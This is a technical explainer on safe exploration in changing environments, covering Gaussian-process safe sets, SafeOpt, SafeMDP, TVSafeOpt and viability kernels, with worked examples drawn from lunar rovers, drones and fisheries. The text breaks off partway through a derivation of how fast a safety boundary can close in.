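# How an agent can run out of safe actions when the safe set shrinks

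## Safe sets learned from observations when nothing changes

A solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole has to keep its panels in sunlight while the shadows around it move. NASA plans to send one there, the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover (VIPER), in 2027, according to Xinhua's *NASA advances lunar rover development for future Moon Base* (2026). VIPER will search for water in craters that sunlight never reaches. The Sun near the pole may climb only 10 degrees above the horizon, so long shadows sweep across the ground. The rover cannot withstand more than 50 hours of continuous darkness, according to NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations*, so its planners design routes that move away from the shadows.

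The shadows can move faster than the rover. Fong (2025), in *Rover Design and Mission Operations*, gives their speed as 0.1 to 1.8 centimetres per second. The rover averages about 0.8 centimetres per second, including stops for commands and navigation, and its batteries allow nine hours of work in the dark. A delay can therefore matter more than a wrong turn. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, describe a rover that suffers two faults while crossing a shadowed crater. Either fault might be harmless in sunlight, but in the crater the second makes the rover miss a charging period, after which nothing it does can keep the battery from running flat.

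VIPER's planners have maps of the terrain and can compute the shadows in advance. The problem is harder for a robot that has to learn from its own observations where and when it is safe. If it enters only places that it has good evidence are safe, can a change in conditions still leave it with no permitted move, even though each of its predictions was correct? And how should it plan so that it still has a next move?

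These questions belong to safe exploration, a field between reinforcement learning, control theory and robotics that studies how a system can learn about its surroundings without doing anything dangerous. Most of the theory began with surroundings that stay the same. In that setting, under the usual assumptions, the robot does not run out of safe moves. The reasons for this matter because the problems discussed later arise when those reasons no longer hold.

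### The safety function and the two safe sets

Researchers in this field call the robot an agent and each situation it can be in a state. In the simplest models, each state is one of finitely many cells on a map, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know which states are safe.

The safety function g(t, s) measures how safe state s is at time t. For a rover, it might be the amount of light falling on a cell. The designer fixes a threshold h, and the state is safe when g(t, s) ≥ h. The true safe set contains every state that is safe at a given time. The certified safe set contains the states that the agent can show to be safe, with high probability, from its observations and assumptions. An action is permitted if it leads to a state in the certified safe set for the time the agent arrives. When nothing changes, safety doesn't depend on time, so the function can be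 written as g(s).

Ideally, the certified set lies inside the true safe set. It can be much smaller, which makes the agent miss opportunities but does no harm. The agent also needs somewhere to start, so the methods below all assume a seed set of a few states that it knows are safe before it takes any measurements.

### Estimating safety at places not yet visited

To certify a cell before entering it, the agent has to reason from cells it has measured. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a function from a limited number of noisy readings. For every state, the method gives a mean, the best estimate of g there, and a variance, which measures its uncertainty. Both depend on a kernel k(s, s′), a formula the designer chooses to express how strongly the values of g at two states are correlated. With a typical kernel, a reading in one cell gives a lot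 of information about adjacent cells but hardly any about distant ones.

The arithmetic is short for a single reading. Let the initial mean be zero everywhere, and let the agent read the value y at state s′ with noise of variance ω². For any state s the updated mean μ and variance σ² are

μ(s) = k(s, s′)·y / (k(s′, s′) + ω²)

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, s′)² / (k(s′, s′) + ω²)

The agent turns the mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s) into a confidence interval, μ(s) ± √β·σ(s), whose lower end is the lower bound l(s). A larger β makes the agent more cautious. With an initial variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a reading of y = 1 and β = 2, the interval at the measured cell is 0.85 to 1.13. It is 0.26 to 1.52 at a neighbour with kernel value 0.9, and −1.31 to 1.51 at a distant cell with kernel value 0.1. If the threshold is zero, the lower bound is above it at the first two cells and well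 below it at the third.

A second assumption limits how steeply safety can vary. The safety function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L_s if, for any two states at distance d(s, s′), their values differ by at most L_s·d(s, s′). One good lower bound then protects a whole neighbourhood. If the true value at s′ is at least l(s′), the value at s is at least l(s′) − L_s·d(s, s′), and the agent can certify s whenever

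l(s′) − L_s·d(s, s′) ≥ h

The quantity l(s′) − h is the margin at s′, and each unit of distance from s′ uses up L_s of it. The designer supplies L_s; the agent does not learn it from its readings. The certificates depend on this choice, because too small a constant lets the agent certify unsafe states, while with a very large one it can certify almost nothing beyond the cells it has already measured.

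### From SafeOpt to a moving agent

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) built this rule into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the best option in a set while trying only options it has certified. Each round, it looks at the certified options that might be the best or might help to certify new ones, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. The tests used film ratings and recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. SafeOpt rarely tried an option below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule quickly did.

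SafeOpt can switch directly from one electrode setting to a quite different one, as long as it has certified both. But its certificates spread outward from the seed set. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that if the safe options form disconnected regions, SafeOpt explores only the region it starts in.

A rover has to drive through the cells in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore added two conditions to the certificate. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, works in rounds and keeps a list of states that the agent may visit. A state joins the list when it passes all of these tests:

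- It is certified: some state s′ already on the list satisfies l(s′) − L_s·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
- It is reachable: the agent can get there in one step from a state already on the list.
- It is returnable: from there the agent can get back to a state already on the list, in any number of steps, passing only through certified states.

Both additions deal with safe states that have unsafe ones around them. The agent may have no safe way to enter such a state, so the certificate is not yet useful. Or it may be able to enter safely but not leave safely. For example, driving down a slope can be safe where driving back up is not. An agent that checks only its next cell would drive to the bottom without breaking a rule and be stuck there.

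Turchetta and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars. The rover could move in four directions and climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold limited it to 25. A crater in one corner of the area was possible to enter but not to leave. A version of the method without the returnability test respected the slope limit but quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version kept the returnability test but dropped the safety threshold. Because the movement model alone treats Mars as flat, this version classed every state as one it could return from, crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The full method stayed out of the crater and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 iterations.

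### An example with seven cells

Suppose the agent is on a line of cells, numbered from 0 where it stands. The threshold is h = 0, and the Lipschitz constant is L_s = 0.1 per cell. After some readings, the lower bound at cell 0 is l = 0.35, and the agent has no useful information about any other cell.

| Distance from cell 0 | Lowest possible value of g | Certified | Agent may enter from |
|---|---|---|---|
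| 0 | 0.35 | yes | the start |
| 1 | 0.25 | yes | round 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | yes | round 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | yes | round 3 |
| 4 | −0.05 | no | – |

The bound at cell 0 is enough to certify that cell and three more on each side, seven in all. Cell 4 may be safe, but the agent cannot rule out that g falls by 0.1 at every step on the way there. The last column comes from the reachability test, which lets the list of visitable cells grow by one cell in each direction per round, so the agent needs three rounds before it can visit all seven.

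New measurements expand the certified set. If the agent drives to cell 3 and its measurements there raise the lower bound to 0.25, it can certify two cells further on, as far as cell 5. The set then has nine cells.

If we add a ledge between cells 2 and 3 that the rover can drop down but not climb, cell 3 fails the returnability test. It still has a guaranteed value of 0.05 and is one step from cell 2, but the only way out leads to cell 4, which the agent has not certified. The agent may therefore visit only six of its seven certified cells. If the rover can wait in place, it could stay in cell 3 forever without harm as long as nothing changes, so the test here protects its ability to keep exploring.

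### Why the certified set never shrinks

A lower bound taken directly from the latest estimate can fall as well as rise. Suppose the interval at cell 0 is initially 0.35 to 0.95, and a few low readings then change it to 0.28 to 0.70. With a lower bound of 0.28, the agent can certify only two cells on each side, so it loses two of its seven cells even though nothing in the world has changed.

SafeOpt and SafeMDP avoid this by intersecting the intervals. The agent keeps only the values that lie in every interval computed so far, here 0.35 to 0.70. In practice, it keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each state, so this bound cannot fall. This is valid because g(s) is one fixed number, so if every interval contains it, their intersection does too.

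The argument needs all the intervals to be right together, and β has to be large enough for that. Both algorithms use the same formula in their proofs:

β_n = 2B + 300·γ_n·log³(n/δ)

Here n counts the rounds, B limits how irregular g may be, γ_n is the most information that n noisy readings could give about g, and δ is the probability of failure the designer will accept. With this choice, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the intervals for all states in all rounds contain the true values.

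The rest follows by induction. Suppose the list of visitable states has lost no states so far, and take a state that the agent certified in the last round using some state s′. That s′ is still on the list, its lower bound is at least as high as before, and the distance between the two states is the same, so the certificate still holds. The old routes in and out also remain usable, since they run through states that are still certified. Turchetta and colleagues use this to prove that the certified set and the list of visitable states never lose a state from one round to the next.

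They also show that the agent can travel between any two states on the list without leaving the certified set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has found every state it could safely have reached, up to a chosen accuracy.

The guarantee is much stronger than what the Mars simulation tested. In the single-reading example above, accepting a 5% chance of failure makes the formula's intervals extend more than 130 standard deviations on each side, compared with about 1.4 when β = 2. An agent using intervals that wide would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues set β = 2 in their simulation, which aims at safety in each round separately rather than over the whole run. They also used the latest intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, and they had to tune the kernel to get both safety and satisfactory exploration.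 The simulation is therefore good evidence that returnability matters on real terrain, but it does not test the claim that the certified set never shrinks, which rests on the proof.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) later extended the construction from grids to vehicles with continuous, non-linear motion. It keeps the lower bounds that only rise and the safe way back to a known safe set. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, a newer paper by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, presents a method that lets the agent learn how its own vehicle moves while staying safe.

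The step that keeps old lower bounds is unreliable for a rover in moving shadows. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) use the changing light at the lunar poles as one of their motivating cases in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*. They observe that, when safety does not change, returning to the previous certified set is enough only because those states are surely still safe. A reading of bright sunlight from an hour ago gives a correct lower bound on the light at that hour, but the rover needs one for the hour when it arrives.

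## How a learned safe set shrinks when conditions change

A cell can drop out of a rover's certified set because a shadow has reached it and made it too dark to enter, in which case the true safe set has shrunk. A cell can also drop out while it is still in full sun, because the rover's information about it is out of date. If the rover has not observed the cell for an hour, it may be unable to rule out that a shadow has arrived since.

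A new measurement can return a cell to the certified set if the rover lost it only because its knowledge was out of date, but not if the cell has gone dark. Until it measures again, the rover usually can't tell which has happened, because the certified set looks the same in both cases.

### How long a reading lasts

An old reading is useful only with an assumption about how fast safety can change. The simplest assumption treats time like distance, using a second Lipschitz constant, L_t, to limit how much g can change at any state in one time step. The designer has to supply L_t, as with L_s. Wachi and colleagues rely on the same kind of limit in ST-SafeMDP, their planner for a moving agent.

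Suppose a reading at s′ gave the lower bound l(s′), and n steps have passed since. The value at s′ is still at least l(s′) − L_t·n, so the agent can certify a state s if

l(s′) − L_s·d(s, s′) − L_t·n ≥ h

This example uses the line of cells again, with a threshold of zero, a lower bound of 0.35 at cell 0 and L_s = 0.1 per cell. L_t is also 0.1 per step, and the agent takes no further readings.

| Steps since the reading | Lower bound at cell 0 | Certified cells | Truly safe cells if nothing changes | Truly safe cells if safety falls as fast as L_t allows |
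|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 7 | all | 7 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5 | all | 5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3 | all | 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | all | 1 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0 | all | 0 |

The last two columns show two worlds the agent might be in. In one, g is 0.6 in every cell and stays there. In the other, g starts at 0.35 in cell 0, drops by 0.1 with each cell further away, and falls by 0.1 everywhere at each step. The agent's original reading fits both, so it has to allow for the worse one. After four steps it has no certified cell left, even if every cell on the line is safe.

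Without new information, the agent can certify a state with margin m for at most m / L_t more steps. Here L_t is 0.1, so cell 0, with a margin of 0.35, stays certified for three steps, and cell 2, with a margin of 0.15, for one. Cell 3 has a margin of 0.05, so the agent can no longer certify it at the next step.

This affects plans as well as memories, because an action is permitted only if the cell will be safe on arrival. Suppose the agent plans to drive outwards from cell 0 without taking readings on the way. It would reach cell 1 after one step, when the guaranteed value there is 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.15. It would reach cell 2 after two steps, when the guaranteed value is −0.05. Seven cells are certified when the agent takes the reading, but it can plan only one cell ahead in either direction. If nothing changed, it could plan a route to cell 3.

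A moving agent would normally keep measuring, so its certified set can move with it. Suppose the agent drives one cell to the right at each step, and each new reading gives a lower bound of 0.35 at its current cell. It always has seven certified cells, its own and three on each side. After four steps it is at cell 4, and the set runs from cell 1 to cell 7. The set is as large as before but no longer includes cell 0, where the agent started.

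As with L_s, setting L_t too small makes the certificates unreliable, and setting it too large makes them expire almost at once. If a sharp-edged shadow can take a cell from full light, say g = 1, to none within one step, L_t has to be at least 1, and a margin of 0.35 lasts less than one step. The same constant also applies to cells that no shadow will come near for days.

### Adding time to the kernel

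A Gaussian process can express the same loss of information without a hard limit on the rate of change. The designer makes the kernel depend on time as well as place, so that it describes how strongly the value at one state and time is correlated with the value at another state and time. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, analyse a common version, which multiplies an ordinary kernel for space, k_S, by a factor that decays with the time between two readings:

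k((s, t), (s′, t′)) = k_S(s, s′) · (√(1 − ε))^|t − t′|

Here ε, a number between 0 and 1, is the rate of drift. The formula describes a setting where the function at each step is √(1 − ε) times the previous function plus √ε times a newly drawn random one.

With ε = 0.1 and the same numbers as the single-reading example in the previous section, the estimate at the measured cell changes over time as follows if the agent doesn't measure again.

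| Steps since the reading | Mean | Variance | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.04 |

The mean drifts slowly back towards zero, its value before the reading, but most of the fall in the lower bound comes from the growing variance. With a threshold of zero, the cell leaves the safe set at the fourth step. In the Gaussian process, an old reading has much the same effect as a distant one. The decay factor for two steps is 0.9, so after two steps the agent knows exactly as much about this cell as it knew at the start about a neighbour with kernel value 0.9.

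The kernel differs from L_t in two ways that matter for safety. First, under L_t the lower bound falls by the same amount at every step indefinitely, whereas under the kernel it falls steeply at first and then levels off, because the variance can't rise above its initial value. Second, L_t is a limit on drift, but ε only describes typical drift, so a large jump in one step is improbable under the kernel but still possible. The intervals are therefore only as reliable as the designer's assumptions about how conditions change.

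The kernel can also reflect when change is likely. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) considers several agents that adjust their controllers at the same time, each knowing only its own settings and those of its neighbours. The function that links everyone's settings to safety is fixed, but to a single agent it seems to change, because the same settings can give a different result once agents it can't observe have altered theirs. The paper uses time to stand in for these hidden choices. Its kernel allows the most abrupt changes halfway through a run, because the agents start cautiously, explore more widely in the middle and then settle down. The paper tests the method in simulation, including on a convoy of vehicles.

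### TVSafeOpt

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) extends SafeOpt to changing conditions. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, looks for a system's best setting while the quality and safety of every setting may change. The algorithm combines a space-and-time kernel with a limit on change, L(t), which can differ from one time step to the next.

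Each round has four steps:

1. The Gaussian process gives a confidence interval for every setting at the current time.
2. The algorithm takes the interval it kept from the previous round, widens it by L(t) at both ends, and keeps only the values that also lie in the new interval.
3. It builds the new certified set. A setting s enters if some setting s′ in the previous set satisfies l(s′) − L_s·d(s, s′) − L(t) ≥ h.
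4. It tries one setting from the certified set, records the result and starts the next round. If the set is empty, it stops.

The second step replaces the rule that made SafeOpt's lower bounds permanent. In the earlier example, SafeOpt intersected the intervals 0.35 to 0.95 and 0.28 to 0.70 and kept 0.35 to 0.70. With L(t) = 0.1, TVSafeOpt first widens the old interval by 0.1 on each side, to 0.25 to 1.05. The intersection is then 0.28 to 0.70, so the lower bound falls from 0.35 to 0.28. The old interval still limits how far the lower bound can fall. If the new interval had been 0.15 to 0.70, TVSafeOpt would have used 0.25 as the lower bound.

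The extra L(t) in the third step allows for change when the algorithm carries certificates over from one set to the next. If L(t) and L_s are both 0.1, as in the line of cells, this term alone shrinks the safe set by one cell on each side.

Li and her co-authors prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe when it is tried. The proof uses SafeOpt's assumptions and also assumes that L(t) is a correct limit on change. Like SafeOpt's, it proceeds by induction. If the old interval contained the old value, and the value has moved by at most L(t), then the widened interval contains the new value. The bounds stay correct from round to round, but they can fall, and the safe set can shrink.

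The theorem covers only the settings that the algorithm tries, so it doesn't guarantee that there will always be one to try. Each certified set grows out of the one before, so an empty set can't recover by itself. According to Li and colleagues, the set may become empty because the safe region has disappeared or because the algorithm's caution has excluded settings that are still safe. These two cases correspond to the last two columns of the table for the line of cells. The agent can't tell from an empty set alone which has happened, and what it should do next is a separate problem.

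TVSafeOpt needs only a setting that is known to be safe at the beginning, whereas earlier algorithms for safe optimisation under change needed one known to be safe at all times. It can therefore handle problems in which no single setting stays safe throughout, but it has no guaranteed safe setting to fall back on if its certified set becomes empty.

### What the caution costs

One of the two experiments that Li and colleagues report uses a synthetic problem in which the initial safe point becomes unsafe over time. SafeOpt has no way to revoke a safety certificate for being old, whereas TVSafeOpt can abandon the starting point and follow the safe region.

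The other experiment is a realistic case study on gas compressors. According to the paper, TVSafeOpt performs well in both. However, L(t) has to cover the fastest change that might occur, so when conditions change more slowly, the algorithm may exclude safe settings, possibly including the best one available.

Li and colleagues prove that TVSafeOpt comes close to the best reachable setting, but only for periods when the problem stops changing. In a fixed problem, intervals only get narrower, so it is possible to calculate how many measurements the algorithm needs to estimate every relevant setting to the required accuracy. If the problem keeps changing, the algorithm may never reach that accuracy, because it measures one setting per round while its information about the others gets older. The best setting may also move. Once change stops, L(t) is zero and old intervals no longer widen, so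 the argument for a fixed problem applies again.

This difficulty arises even without safety constraints. Mandl and Kekkonen study optimisation in that setting and measure an algorithm's regret, the amount by which its choices fall short of the best available at the time. They note that no algorithm can in general bring its average regret down to zero while the function keeps drifting, but they bound the average in terms of the drift rate, ε. For one widely used smooth kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is proportional to ε^(1/4), so drift that is 16 times slower only halves the bound.

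### Starting again after a detected change

TVSafeOpt needs to know in advance how fast conditions can change. *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that doesn't need an estimate of this rate. It treats the problem as fixed and compares each new measurement with the model's prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm discards its data and starts again.

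*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) added this trigger to SafeOpt. The algorithm tuned four settings of the position controller on a small quadcopter. When it detected a change, it returned to a backup controller and built a new safe set from there.

In simulation, the gains of the drone's separate tilt controller were cut to 65% of their original values. A version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs. The event-triggered version never crashed, but neither did a version that stopped exploring early and kept the best controller it had found. On the real drone, with the gains cut to 40%, each of the other two versions crashed in two of ten runs, and the event-triggered version in none. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from that difference. The simulation is stronger evidence, at least against continuing to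 explore with an out-of-date safe set.

The trigger also avoids needless caution. When the drone switched to a new flight path that barely affected its performance, the algorithm kept its data. TVSafeOpt, with its L(t) above zero, would have widened its intervals even if nothing had changed.

The weakness of this method is that it detects a change only after it has happened. Holzapfel and colleagues can guarantee safety only if the algorithm detects every change that matters, the settings in use when the change occurs don't cause a failure, and the backup controller is safe under all conditions. The method is meant for systems that change abruptly but rarely, and it would miss a drift slow enough to keep each surprise below the threshold. Changes are also harder to detect during exploration, because the algorithm deliberately tries settings with uncertain outcomes, where the threshold is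 wider. For a rover at the lunar pole, the backup would have to be a place that is always lit and always within reach, and there may be no such place.

### Safe optimisation under change in 2026

According to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, there are still two main strategies for handling data that go stale. A designer can build assumptions about change into the model, or use a model that doesn't include time and delete old data, either through resets or by keeping only the most recent readings. They see an advantage in the first strategy when good prior knowledge about the changes exists. When it doesn't, which is often, methods that detect change look more promising.

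Few studies have tested safe exploration on real machines when the problem changes over time. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which an algorithm of this family tuned a controller directly on hardware. Sixteen of them involved safe exploration. Only two dealt with a problem that changed over time, and both were among those sixteen. One was the drone study, and the other concerned precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry.

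Choosing the constants is another unsolved problem. Most hardware studies on safe exploration fix the parameters of the Gaussian process in advance and set β to a convenient value such as 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues observe that this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, though it may still produce cautious behaviour. They call for a demonstration outside the laboratory of how to determine such values before tuning begins. Changing conditions add at least one more value to find, such as L_t, the kernel's decay rate or a trigger's threshold.

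Newer theory gives more support to a constant β for average performance, but not for safety. Mandl and Kekkonen show that their regret bound holds with a β that never grows, because a model that forgets can't become permanently overconfident about any one place. Their proof limits the chance of error in each round separately, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold over the whole run. If the intervals failed independently with a probability of 1% per round, the chance of at least one failure in 100 rounds would be about 63%.

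Other recent work tries to correct the intervals using observed errors. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) builds on a version of SafeOpt that uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the size of past prediction errors. One of its examples is a medical study that moves to a different hospital halfway through. If the researchers can see that patients at the new hospital differ in age, they can give more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. The method covers both sudden shifts and gradual drift, but its user has to know or detect which is happening.

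The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed safety rule can become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change, and proposes generating the rule from a forecast. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the risk that an agent will violate safety constraints when its environment changes faster than it adapts.

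Most of the hardware evidence comes from repeated trials. Stenger and colleagues name this as a main limitation of the field and call for research on less repetitive, more dynamic tasks. A drone can land between trials and try any certified setting on its next flight, but a rover has to start each move from where the last one ended, so it may be unable to reach any of the certified cells elsewhere on the map in time.

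## Being safe now and being able to stay safe

A rover can be in full sunlight but too far away to reach any ground that will still be lit when the next shadow arrives. Its current position is safe, but no sequence of moves will keep it safe. The rover that Lamarre and colleagues describe is in this situation after its second fault in the crater, even though its battery still holds charge.

Viability theory is the mathematics of the difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe. Jean-Pierre Aubin set it out in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. A viable state is a safe state from which some sequence of actions keeps the agent safe for the whole period considered. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states.

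*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2018) applies these definitions to fishing off Peru. Its model follows the stocks of anchovy and of hake, which eat anchovy. The safety limits are 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake, and the fleet must also be able to land a minimum catch every year. In the model, when both stocks are exactly at their limits, they can sustain an anchovy catch of 5.4 million tonnes a year.

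Now suppose there are 400,000 tonnes of hake and the anchovy stock is still 7 million tonnes. The state is safe because both stocks meet their limits. But it is not viable, because the extra hake eat so many anchovy that, with the same catch, the model's anchovy stock falls to about 5.3 million tonnes a year later. De Lara and colleagues note that the viability kernel is generally smaller than the set of acceptable states, as it is here.

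In a viable state, some sequence of actions keeps the agent safe, but the agent still has to choose it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore defines a separate feasible set for each policy, or rule for choosing actions. This set contains the states from which the agent stays safe if it follows that policy. A state outside one policy's feasible set may still be viable, because a better policy could keep the agent safe. No policy can do so from a state outside the viability kernel, even if that state is currently safe.

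When constraints move, viability depends on the time as well as the place. The same cell can be viable at noon but not at one o'clock, even if it is sunlit at both times. Greiff, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal viability regulation for control affine systems*, adapt the theory to moving constraints, which they say most earlier results did not cover. They call a moving set viable if, from every state in it at the start, at least one course of action keeps the system inside the set as it moves. If a moving safe set fails this test, only part of it is viable.

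### Working backwards from the final time

If the agent knows the true safe set at every future time, it can find the viability kernel by starting at the end. Let S_t be the true safe set at time t, V_t the viability kernel at time t, and T the final time. Then

V_T = S_T

V_t = {s in S_t : some action leads from s to a state in V_(t+1)}

At the final time T, every safe state is viable because no steps remain. One step earlier, a state is viable if it is safe and some action leads to a viable state at time T. The calculation repeats this test for each earlier step, back to the present.

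The recursion finds exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe to the end. From any state in V_t, the agent can move to a state in V_(t+1), from there to one in V_(t+2), and so on to the end. Conversely, if a safe sequence of actions exists, every state along it passes the test.

An agent also can't re-enter the kernel once it has left, because a safe state with an action leading back into the kernel would be viable by definition. An agent can therefore make its decisive mistake well before anything unsafe happens, and good decisions afterwards can't undo it.

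De Lara and colleagues give a procedure for fixed constraints. It starts with all acceptable states and removes those from which every action leads outside the set, then repeats the test on the states that remain. If a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the viability kernel for all time, and the procedure can stop. With moving constraints it generally can't stop there, because the safe set is different at each step.

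### A safe interval that shrinks faster than the agent can move

Suppose an agent at position x on a line has a top speed of 1 and can stop or turn round instantly. The safe interval shrinks until t = 4, and during that time the agent is safe if |x| ≤ 10 − 2t. From then on, it is safe if |x| ≤ 2.

From t = 4 onwards, every safe position is viable because the agent can stay where it is. At t = 3 the safe interval runs from −4 to 4, but the agent can move only one unit before t = 4, so only positions from −3 to 3 are viable. Working back in the same way gives the rest of the table.

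| Time | Safe positions | Viable positions | Share of the safe interval that is not viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | −6 to 6 | 40% |
| 1 | −8 to 8 | −5 to 5 | 37.5% |
| 2 | −6 to 6 | −4 to 4 | 33% |
| 3 | −4 to 4 | −3 to 3 | 25% |
| 4 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 0% |

At the start, 40% of the safe interval consists of positions from which the agent cannot stay safe. For example, an agent at x = 8 is two units inside the boundary. If it immediately moves inward at full speed, its position at time t is 8 − t, while the boundary is at 10 − 2t. They meet at x = 6 when t = 2. One time unit later, the agent is at 5 and the boundary is at 4, so the agent is outside the safe interval.

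The agent always knows where the boundary is and will be at every later time, and what each of its moves will do. If it moves in whole units and checks only that its next position will be safe, it detects no problem at first. At t = 0 it may wait or move inward. At t = 1 it may only move inward, and at t = 2 it has no permitted actions.

By the same calculation, the boundary reaches an agent that starts at any position x between 6 and 10 at time 10 − x. This gives the agent one time unit if it starts at 9 and three if it starts at 7. An agent that starts at 6 reaches 2 just as the boundary stops there, so it survives with no margin.

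The kernel also gives the latest time to leave each position. At time t it extends to 6 − t, so an agent at x = 5 can wait until t = 1 and an agent at x = 3 until t = 3. An agent whose policy is never to move stays safe only if it starts within 2 of the centre, although starting positions between 2 and 6 are viable under other policies.

The final time has to be late enough. Here t = 4 works because the interval doesn't change afterwards. If the agent looked only as far as t = 2, the recursion would count every safe position at t = 2 as viable. The kernel at t = 0 would then appear to extend to 8, because the agent at x = 8 is still just inside the safe interval when the calculation ends.

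### Reachable, returnable and viable states

If the surroundings don't change and the agent can wait in place, every safe state is viable. This is why the cell below the ledge in the earlier example was viable, even though it was not returnable.

In a changing environment, a state can be returnable without being viable. Suppose the agent in the shrinking interval is at x = 7 at t = 0 and has already certified the positions from −6 to 6. It can move back to x = 6 by t = 1, when the safe interval still extends to 8, so it passes the returnability test. But x = 6 was viable only at t = 0. By t = 1 the kernel extends only to 5, so the agent cannot stay safe even if it goes back.

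Reachability concerns what the agent can get to from where it is now. At t = 0, x = −5 is as viable as x = 5, but an agent at x = 5 can't use it because the safe interval shrinks past −5 long before the agent can cross the ten units between them. A map of viable states is therefore useful only together with the agent's position and speed.

### Inevitable collision states

When collision is the only danger, roboticists call a state outside the kernel an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2004) introduced the term in *Inevitable collision states* for a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. A robot that avoids all such states always has some way to avoid a collision.

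Momentum alone can put an agent in a state where it is safe now but can't avoid a later collision. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a large wall. At low speeds, the region made up of these states is about the same as the obstacle, but it grows much larger as the speed rises.

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works out its size for a robot on a straight line, assuming that the robot has complete information, including the future motion of every object. If the robot's speed is v and its greatest deceleration is a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Any position closer than that to a fixed object ahead is doomed. If the object is moving towards the robot at speed v_b, the distance grows to

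(v + v_b)² / 2a

The robot and the object approach each other at a combined speed of v + v_b. The robot has to reduce this to zero before they meet, by braking and then reversing until it is moving away as fast as the object is approaching. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to avoid a fixed object. If the object approaches at 1 metre per second, it needs 4.5 metres. A robot that treats the object as stationary would wrongly classify a distance of 3 metres as safe.

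Fraichard found that error in robots already working among people. The robotic tour guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox used a collision-avoidance method that accounted for the robot's braking but treated moving people as stationary. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in a railway station, accounted for people's motion but ignored collisions beyond a set time ahead. A robot that looks only a limited time ahead may accept a state from which it can delay a collision but not prevent it, as with the final time in the shrinking interval. Fraichard argues that a robot among moving objects should in general look ahead without a time limit, or at least until it reaches a goal that is itself safe.

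None of these robots had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard suggests, without having tested it, that this was only because the people around them got out of the way. A rover on the Moon can't count on such help, because shadows don't move to avoid it.

In *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (2019), Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari prefer viability theory when a robot has to satisfy other constraints as well as avoiding collisions. A rover's need for sunlight is one such constraint. But neither framework can keep a robot safe where its surroundings make that impossible. In an earlier paper, *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, the same authors acknowledge that permanent safety is not possible in general among moving obstacles, though their method achieves it in two special cases.

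*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* offers a weaker guarantee for unknown, changing surroundings, namely that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This makes sense for a robot among pedestrians, who can walk around it, but it would be of little use to a rover that has stopped in the path of a long shadow.

### How fast the boundary can close in

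The agent at x = 8 fails because the boundary moves at speed 2 and the agent at speed 1. The general condition comes from asking what happens to an agent that is exactly on the boundary, where g(t, x) = h. To stay safe, it has to be able to keep g from falling any further. As the agent moves, g changes at the rate

dg/dt = ∂g/∂t + ∇g · v

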